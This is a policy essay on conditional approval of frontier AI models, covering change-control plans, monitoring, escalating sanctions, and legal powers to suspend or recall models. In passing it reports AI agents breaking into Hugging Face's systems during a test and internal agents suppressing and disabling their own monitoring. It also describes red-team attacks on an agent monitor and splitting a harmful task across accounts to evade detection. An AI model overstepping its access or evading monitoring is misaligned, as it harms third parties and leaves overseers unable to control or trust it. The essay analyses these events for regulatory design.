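The maker of a tool that finds tumours in X-rays, for example, might plan to retrain it every three months on new images. The company could promise to test each version on the same 5,000 scans and release only those that miss no more tumours than the approved version. The plan wouldn't cover a later change to make the tool diagnose pneumonia as well. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to several routes to market and explains when a change still requires a new submission.

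An approval for a frontier model could include a similar list:

| Change | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Faster replies or stricter safeguards | Tell the regulator afterwards |
| A small amount of further training | Repeat the agreed tests, and release the update if the results stay within set limits |
| A new classifier | Put it through a round of outside attacks first |
| Looser safeguards, new tools or longer unattended tasks | Get permission for the change |
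| A new underlying model, or publication of the weights | Apply for a new approval |

Such a list would have been useful when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, because the reported terms didn't specify how far Anthropic could loosen its new classifier. Under a change plan, Anthropic could have made small adjustments immediately, and both sides would have known which changes needed permission.

Small updates can add up to a large change. If each update is allowed to raise a model's score on a dangerous task by 3%, ten updates can raise it by 34%. The developer should therefore compare every update with the version the regulator approved, instead of with the previous update.

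Change plans will also be less reliable for frontier models than for X-ray software. A tumour is either in the image or not, so the manufacturer can check whether retraining has made the tool worse. Further training of a general-purpose model could improve its coding and also improve abilities that none of the agreed tests measure. The regulator could add new, unannounced tests for each update and require a full review after a certain number of updates.

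Developers will want to describe a new model as an update to an old one, so the plan needs a definition of a new model that an inspector can check. A model might count as new if its developer didn't start from the approved model's weights, or if the further training used more than a tenth of the computing power used to train the original.

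## How could the conditions be monitored and enforced?

To enforce a condition, a regulator needs evidence that a developer has broken it, and the developer of a hosted model holds most of that evidence. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know about the breach. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

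### What would show a breach?

**Limits on users.** The developer's records show who opened an account, but not who is using it. If someone steals a vetted engineer's password, the developer can't easily tell the thief from the engineer. A reseller can buy one account and pass hundreds of customers' requests through it, and the developer sees a single busy customer. An account that is active day and night from several countries is suspicious, but a large company with many offices looks much the same.

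The regulator can get better evidence by having its own staff try to get around the access restrictions. They could apply with false papers or offer to buy access from resellers. If 200 attempts all fail, the 3/*n* rule puts the success rate for those methods below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, though a criminal may know a better method.

Auditors check compliance with limits on use by examining logs, and they assume that the logs are complete. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer's staff could also delete embarrassing records.

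To make tampering detectable, the developer can send the regulator a hash of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from them. If anyone later alters the logs, recalculating the hash will give a different code. The regulator doesn't have to read the logs unless there is a dispute. A hash can't reveal a conversation that the system never recorded, so auditors should also compare the number of logged requests with the number customers paid for.

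The developer also has to keep the logs until the auditor arrives. If it kept them for only 30 days, as Anthropic does by default for verified users, an auditor who came after six months would find about a sixth of them. The approval could require the developer to keep a random sample for longer, which would intrude less on customers than keeping everything.

Even with complete logs, a developer can miss a harmful task that someone has split into harmless parts. An attacker might use one account to map a company's network, another to learn about a flaw in its login software and a third to write a program that compresses files and sends them elsewhere. An ordinary engineer could need help with any of these tasks. The developer can sometimes link the accounts through a shared payment card or code that appears in all three. It can't do this if the attacker uses a different company's model for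 each part, unless the companies share information about suspicious accounts.

Limits on scale are fairly easy to check because the developer already meters usage for billing. A cap on accounts needs a cap on total requests as well, or one reseller's account could serve thousands of people. The regulator can compare the developer's figures with records from the cloud company that runs the model. If the developer reports ten million sessions a day but rents enough machines to serve forty million, it should have to explain the difference, though it may be using the extra machines for research.

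Anyone can test whether a model has been shut off after its approval expires by sending it a request. A study needs milestones before its final deadline, or the regulator will learn of delays too late. For the nine-month novice trial described earlier, the laboratory might have to confirm that it had recruited 160 of the 320 beginners by the third month. If it had recruited only 40, the regulator would have six months' warning. Someone would still have to check the study's quality, because milestones only track its progress.

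**Duties to report incidents.** A developer that hides an incident won't supply the evidence, so the regulator has to hear from victims and employees. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two useful channels that the European Commission's AI Office has opened. One lets people with inside knowledge of a developer report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, and the other takes complaints from companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints form doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A victim like Hugging Face might not work for the developer or build on its model, so it seems to have no channel of its own for reporting breaches of those duties.

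### Inspectors who live near the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, according to the NRC. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether they have safety concerns. To keep them objective, the NRC discourages them from joining plant employees' social activities and reassigns them after at most seven years.

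A federal regulation available on FindLaw requires nuclear plants to give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. One NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant.

In March 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided to cut its routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, while keeping two resident inspectors at every plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites 25 years of safe operation and says some inspections produced very few findings. The low number of findings could mean that the inspections were unnecessary, or that operators followed the rules because they expected to be inspected. Frontier AI developers have no comparable safety record to justify light inspection.

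Putting two resident inspectors at each of five developers would take ten people, a third of the roughly 30 staff Rasser counts at CAISI. The inspectors would need to understand training code and monitoring systems well enough to notice when something was missing, and people who can do that earn far more at the companies they would inspect than in government.

### Evaluators inside the companies

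In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Anthropic's program began in October. Six people from METR got company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute the removals.

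Anthropic compared METR's access to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. But Anthropic picked METR, whereas a bank can't pick its examiners. METR also can't see customer data. It may not need that data to judge whether Anthropic's models and practices are dangerous, but without it METR couldn't check who is using a model or for what. An evaluator enforcing the conditions of an approval would need at least a protected way to examine samples of customer records.

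OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Many AI safety researchers told NPR that this fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

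Short outside tests can find flaws in a company's monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had run a similar test at Anthropic in March, according to METR. Both tests covered only agents used inside the companies, so they don't show how well either company monitors its customers.

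Financial ties to a developer can compromise an evaluator even when its access is good. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. A regulator could charge developers a fee and choose the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator would lose work by upsetting a developer.

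The approval should also specify what access outside evaluators will get. Otherwise the developer could decide this after they arrive, which would give it too much control over what they find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. They also say evaluators often get little information and little time.

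### Annual audits and CAISI

Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An annual audit can show whether a company followed its written procedures over the year, such as keeping logs and training staff, but it is too slow for conditions on a particular model. The system card for Astra's successor came 75 days after Astra, and at that pace a developer could release four or five models between audits.

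CAISI is the obvious federal body to do the checking, but it is small. Its fiscal 2026 budget was $10 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, though Sexton gives a figure of $15 million. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, about seven times CAISI's annual budget. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need about $100 million.

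More money wouldn't fix CAISI's lack of authority. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July that no federal official or AI company has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. By November, it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but had no permanent leader. A White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people argue that closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more funding, but such ties also make it easier to suppress unwelcome findings.

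Outside evaluators currently have better access than the government's testers and more freedom to publish, but neither group can force a developer to do anything.

### Eleven days of turnover

The European Union has the largest fines written specifically for frontier models. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A 3% fine equals about eleven days' turnover.

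Suppose a developer has a turnover of $10 billion a year and makes $2 billion a year in profit from one approved model. Its post-approval study is due, and the developer privately expects the study to fail and end the approval. Delivering the study six months late would earn the developer another $1 billion. The maximum fine is $300 million, or about 55 days of the model's profit, so any delay longer than that would be profitable even if the fine were certain.

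The fine deters delay more effectively when the developer expects to pass. If the chance of failure is 20%, six months of delay is worth $200 million, which is less than the maximum fine. But if the developer thinks it has an even chance of escaping the fine, the expected fine falls to $150 million and delay is profitable again.

A maximum fine of 3% of turnover is far harsher for a company that mostly sells things other than AI models. If a company with a turnover of $400 billion makes $10 billion of that from models, its maximum fine is $12 billion, more than a year of model sales. The companies that depend most on selling models therefore risk the smallest fines relative to what they gain from those sales.

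A daily fine isn't necessarily better, because the definition of a violation matters more than the headline amount. Two US senators have proposed civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). If a late study counts as one violation, a six-month delay would cost up to about $45 million. If each improperly admitted user counts as one, a thousand of them would cost up to $250 million a day.

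### Sanctions that grow with the delay

The table compares these fines with three other sanctions for the developer that expects to fail. The terms of the last three are invented.

| Sanction | Cost of a six-month delay | Gain left from delaying |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $300 million | $700 million |
| $250,000 a day for one violation | $45 million | $955 million |
| Permitted use falls by 20 percentage points at the start of each late month | $667 million | $333 million |
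| No approval for the next model, which was due two months into the delay and would have added $150 million of profit a month | $600 million | $400 million |
| The developer loses $200 million of a deposit for each late month | $1.2 billion | None, and a loss of $200 million |

The developer puts the deposit in escrow, where a third party holds it, before the model goes on sale, so the regulator doesn't have to sue for it later. The deposit should exceed what the developer would earn by delaying a study it knows will fail, because that is when it is most tempted to stall. A small company might need an insurer to guarantee a deposit of $1.2 billion, and the insurer would then have its own reason to check that the study was on track.

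Reducing permitted use penalises the developer and also protects the public, because fewer people use the model while the evidence is missing. In the example, the model is off the market after four months of delay. The developer can still earn $333 million before then, so a deposit slightly larger than that, combined with the reductions, would remove the gain from stalling. Customers would also have to reduce their use, so the developer should tell them about the schedule when they sign up.

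Refusing to approve a company's next model hurts fewer people than withdrawing one already in use, since nobody has built anything on the new model yet. This is probably the best threat against a company that releases models every few months. But refusing approval may leave users with an old model whose safeguards are worse than the new one's. A regulator could make an exception for updates that only improve safety.

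Personal liability works better for false statements than for missed deadlines. A named executive could sign each report to the regulator and face a fine or a ban from similar jobs for a statement they knew to be false. The company could not serve the ban for them. But if executives were liable for every missed deadline, they would insist on deadlines so generous that they could not miss them. FDORA's due diligence rule for drug companies is broader, since a company can break it without lying.

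### Why regulators hold back

A severe sanction deters little if the developer doubts that officials will use it. Withdrawing a model's approval, like withdrawing a drug's, hurts users who did nothing wrong, and a company facing a ruinous penalty will fight it in court. A $1 billion penalty that the regulator imposes in 5% of cases has an expected cost of $50 million. A $100 million penalty that it imposes in 90% of cases has an expected cost of $90 million and causes less disruption each time.

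Foreign governments can object too. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with AI companies. Campaigners urged the office to use its powers early because they expected the first months to shape enforcement for years.

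The AI Office gained those powers on 2 August 2026 and began with the mildest of them, formal requests for information. It sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

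In September, a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Up to early December, accounts of the AI Office's work described information requests and warnings, but no fines or restrictions. Four months is too short to call this a failure, because a regulator has to investigate before it can punish anyone.

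Graduated sanctions give officials something to do between a warning and a recall. Rasser's scale, described earlier, matches the response to the danger. For a late study, the regulator could match it to the length of the delay:

1. On the first day, the regulator publishes the missed deadline and the developer starts to lose its deposit.
2. After 30 days, the developer can't accept new customers.
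3. After 60 days, permitted use starts to fall each month.
4. After 90 days, the regulator stops considering the developer's next model.

Each enforcement step should take effect automatically unless the regulator grants an extension and publishes its reasons. Otherwise officials may stay at the first step indefinitely, much as European drug regulators kept moving deadlines. Automatic steps also help officials withstand lobbying, because punishing a popular company doesn't require a new decision.

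This schedule would be much too slow for a developer that concealed an all-purpose jailbreak or falsified its logs. In that case, the regulator should restrict access the same day and work out the penalty afterwards.

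## How would an approval be revoked, in law and in practice?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, but giving officials the legal power to require a shutdown is harder, because a court may overturn an order based on the wrong statute.

### What the law has to settle

A revocation power needs rules on six matters:

1. The trigger: what lets the regulator act, such as a late study, a breach of the limits on users or a new danger.
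2. The burden of proof: who has to prove the breach or danger, and how convincingly.
3. Emergency suspension: whether the regulator can act before hearing the developer.
4. The time limit: how long a suspension lasts without a fresh decision.
5. Written reasons: what the regulator must tell the developer, including what would end the suspension.
6. Appeal: who reviews the decision, and whether the model stays off in the meantime.

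American law already has some default rules for revoking an approval. Section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, covers federal licences, including approvals. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. It can skip both if the holder broke the rules wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

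A developer with a late post-approval study could therefore wait for the notice, submit the study and keep its approval, but one that falsified its logs would have no right to keep its approval by correcting the violation.

Section 558(c) also weakens expiry dates, much as the European rules for drugs do. If the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the old licence stays valid until the agency decides. Congress could choose a different rule for AI, but would have to do so expressly in the statute.

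Even in an emergency, a regulator that suspends an approval must give the holder a prompt hearing afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend a horse trainer for 15 days without a prior hearing, after one of his horses failed a drug test. But it held that the state had violated his right to due process, because the suspension could have ended before he got a hearing.

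### Is switching off a model censorship?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's national security objections.

This protects AI models only if their output counts as speech. A developer can argue that it shapes its model's answers much as an editor shapes a newspaper, and users can argue that they have a right to receive those answers. The government can reply that a program breaking into a network is an action, whoever wrote it. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a case about a teenager's suicide said she was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

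The closest precedent also concerns export controls. In the 1990s, the government required a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, to get a licence before he published the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had so much discretion. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. The precedent is therefore weak. It also may not extend to AI models, because the panel stressed that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and nobody uses model weights that way.

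A revocation law would be easier to defend in court if its trigger were a dangerous capability, such as breaking into networks, rather than the opinions a model expresses. It could also copy the safeguards the Supreme Court required for film censorship in 1965. A censor who wanted to ban a film had to go to court quickly and prove the case there.

### Was the June order lawful?

Section 558(c) wouldn't have helped Anthropic when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic held no licence for Commerce to revoke, because Commerce was imposing a new licence requirement. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts Commerce's decisions from section 558(c) and from the usual court review. A challenger would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

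Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this one unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreign national anywhere.

The rules cited in the letter were a poor fit. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, one concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China. But the letter also applied to Canadians, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

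The main legal doubt is whether using a model amounts to exporting it. The export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners. A model's weights are technology, but a user who sends a prompt sees only the answer. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

The government could argue that giving foreign companies access to a model amounts to a release, because they can train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay replies that people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program inside the United States as an export.

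Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority at least plausible. Some answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they contained information needed to build a hacking tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop such answers, which was the point in dispute.

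A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies did not authorise President Trump's tariffs, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on this doctrine.

Restricting two models for 18 days is a much smaller matter than imposing worldwide tariffs, but a power to switch off any frontier model is not. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. However, the export statute provides for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

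No court has publicly resolved these questions. Legion, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. The company, some of whose engineers were Canadians working in Canada, told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and violated its contractual right to use the model, and it asked the judge to cancel the order.

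Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling in the case had been reported by early December. The government could argue that the case was moot because there was no order left to cancel. Legion could answer that Commerce had reserved the right to restore the restrictions.

Courts have disagreed in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, a divided appeals panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked for reconsideration. When the government claims national security, a court may therefore accept or reject a thin explanation.

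### The competing American bills

Congress could end this uncertainty by creating an explicit power. Two House bills from July 2026 would do so, as would a draft that Anthropic began circulating in October.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
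| Trigger | An imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage | An imminent risk of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None | None reported |
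| Review | A hearing, then a federal court | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, or an appeals court within 60 days | The judge decides before the suspension starts |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedure. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. If the commerce secretary thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the process would be:

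1. The secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order with published reasons. Each 90-day renewal needs a new finding based on the current facts.
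4. The order ends early if the developer meets conditions that the secretary set out at the start.

This would fix much of what went wrong in June, when Commerce didn't tell Anthropic what the danger was or what would end the restrictions. But until the secretary issued a final order, a court could review only whether the law itself was constitutional. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so it could have begun and ended without a judge seeing the evidence.

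The FRONTIER Act would also ban federal officials from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The ban applies only to restrictions imposed for that reason, so an official who wanted to use export controls again could cite foreign espionage instead.

The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could ignore the advice. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the office that would run the system.

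The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. Its sponsors cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could claim this exclusion, though the government could answer that the test stopped being controlled once the agents reached another company's systems.

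Waiting for an incident makes officials less likely to act on a hunch, but it also means they can't use the power against a danger that someone discovers before it causes harm. Amazon's report on Fable 5, for instance, described no incident of the kind the bill covers.

According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic's draft would bar all other officials and agencies from suspending a model. The threshold is high, and Anthropic has an interest in keeping it that way. But the FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic didn't introduce, uses nearly the same numbers.

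Going to a judge first needn't be slow. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side, in which case the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A statute could let Commerce request such an order for a model and require a full hearing before the order expired. The government would still have to give the judge its evidence at the start, whereas in June it didn't give Anthropic its evidence in writing.

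The bill that senators were drafting in September would let companies go to federal court to challenge a decision to block their models. It would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and CNA reported a month later that the proposal still hadn't moved.

The two House bills and Anthropic's draft address a catastrophe or the imminent threat of one. None of them would let the government stop a model because its developer had missed a study deadline or admitted users it shouldn't have. A conditional approval needs a power to stop the model for violations like these, as well as an emergency power. The power for ordinary violations needs a lower burden of proof and more time for the developer to respond.

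All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would need votes from up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Republican senator Ted Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. A narrow emergency power therefore probably has a better chance of passing than a full approval system.

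### Europe's recall power

The European Commission already has a broader power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can require the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its legal duties or reduce a systemic risk and, "where necessary and appropriate", to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could therefore act on a persistent breach of the rules without waiting for a disaster.

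The provider gets at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent, and the Commission must state its exact grounds. The Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider instead of imposing a restriction. If the provider refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it, and the provider can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But Article 93 sets no time limit on a restriction, and the phrase "necessary and appropriate" makes it hard for a developer to predict which breaches would lose it access to the European market.

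### Copies that nobody can recall

Users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after Commerce's letter arrived. A recall is much harder once people have downloaded a model. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. Meta got some copies taken down, but others kept spreading.

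An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover models made by modifying the original or by training largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The government could still make the model harder to use. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a company that hosts it. A law could require hosting companies to stop offering a dangerous model and websites to remove the download. This would stop casual users, but not a criminal group or foreign government with its own hardware.

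### Taking back part of an approval

For a hosted model, the regulator can often remove the danger without removing the whole product. It has three main options.

Revocation can be limited to one function. If a model damages live networks when it works unattended, the developer can switch off unattended operation and keep the model available for answering questions and reviewing code. This works when the danger depends on a particular tool, but it is less reliable when the danger comes from the model's knowledge, because the only barrier is then a classifier that someone may get past.

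Revocation can mean returning a model to an earlier stage of access, as under the stop rules in the four-step plan. Commerce did something similar in June when it let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 stayed unavailable.

It can also make the developer switch customers' requests automatically to an older model. The developer has to keep that model running, with enough computing capacity for all its potential users. The older model may also have worse safeguards. An approval could require the developer to keep the last approved version ready for six months and rehearse the switch.

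Both House bills allow partial measures. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access, and the AI Kill Switch Act lists slowing the service, disabling functions and returning to an earlier version. Anthropic told California's governor in October that it opposed requiring kill switches for entire models. According to CNA, the company prefers targeted steps such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. Those steps are better when the developer knows where the problem is. OpenAI didn't know during the Hugging Face break-in, so a regulator also needs the option of a full shutdown.

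### Customers who can't do without it

Legion told the court that it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Legion had a reason to exaggerate, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models, but companies clearly start relying on a new model quickly.

Customers' reliance on a model can change the right decision even if the danger stays the same. Suppose a flaw in a model's safeguards has a 10% chance of leading to $5 billion of damage before the developer can fix it, so the expected loss is $500 million. The fix takes 18 days, and each business customer loses $20,000 a day without the model.

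| | Cost of an 18-day suspension | Is it worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers | $360 million | Yes |
| 10,000 customers | $3.6 billion | No |
| 10,000 customers, with an older model that does 90% of the work | $360 million | Yes |

These invented numbers are based on the assumption that the possible damage doesn't grow with the number of customers, which is plausible if one skilled attacker would cause it. If the model had ten times as many customers, suspending it would change from the right decision to the wrong one, unless the customers had an alternative.

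Officials may hesitate to suspend an approval even when the benefits outweigh the harms, because a hospital that loses its software will complain the same day and nobody can identify the attack that the suspension prevented. The FDA backed down from withdrawing the drug midodrine after patients objected, and Makena, another drug, stayed on sale for years after its trial failed. A developer that expects officials to hesitate has a reason to sign up as many important customers as it can before its study is due.

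The approval can limit the disruption from a revocation in advance. It could require the developer to tell customers when the approval expires and what would happen if it were suspended. Hospitals and other essential services could have to show that they can switch to another model before they rely on this one. That would take time and money, but they need a backup anyway, because a hosted model can also fail for technical reasons.

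### If users switch to another model

Withdrawing a model does less good if its users can get the same help elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones since 2023. Anthropic's June forecast for models like Mythos was six to twelve months. These estimates aren't directly comparable, and averages on general tests may understate the gap in a specialised skill such as hacking.

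A revocation delays attackers only until an unrestricted equivalent appears. If a regulator withdraws a model two months after its release, attackers have to wait five months if the equivalent appears seven months after release, but only one month if it appears after three. Even a month may be valuable if defenders use it to patch their systems, but a permanent ban on an ageing model would do little to keep its capabilities from criminals.

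Customers who can switch to a similar model within a day also lose much less from a revocation than assumed in the table. Most would probably choose another American hosted model first, since it would offer similar performance and its developer would have its own safeguards. They are more likely to turn to an unrestricted open-weight model if the regulator suspends every leading hosted model at once.

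Whether revoking an approval helps therefore depends on the reason for it. If the problem is a capability that several models share, suspending one of them mostly moves its users to the others. Rozenshtein noted that in June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. If the problem is one developer's weak safeguards or false reports, moving its users to a more careful competitor is an improvement.
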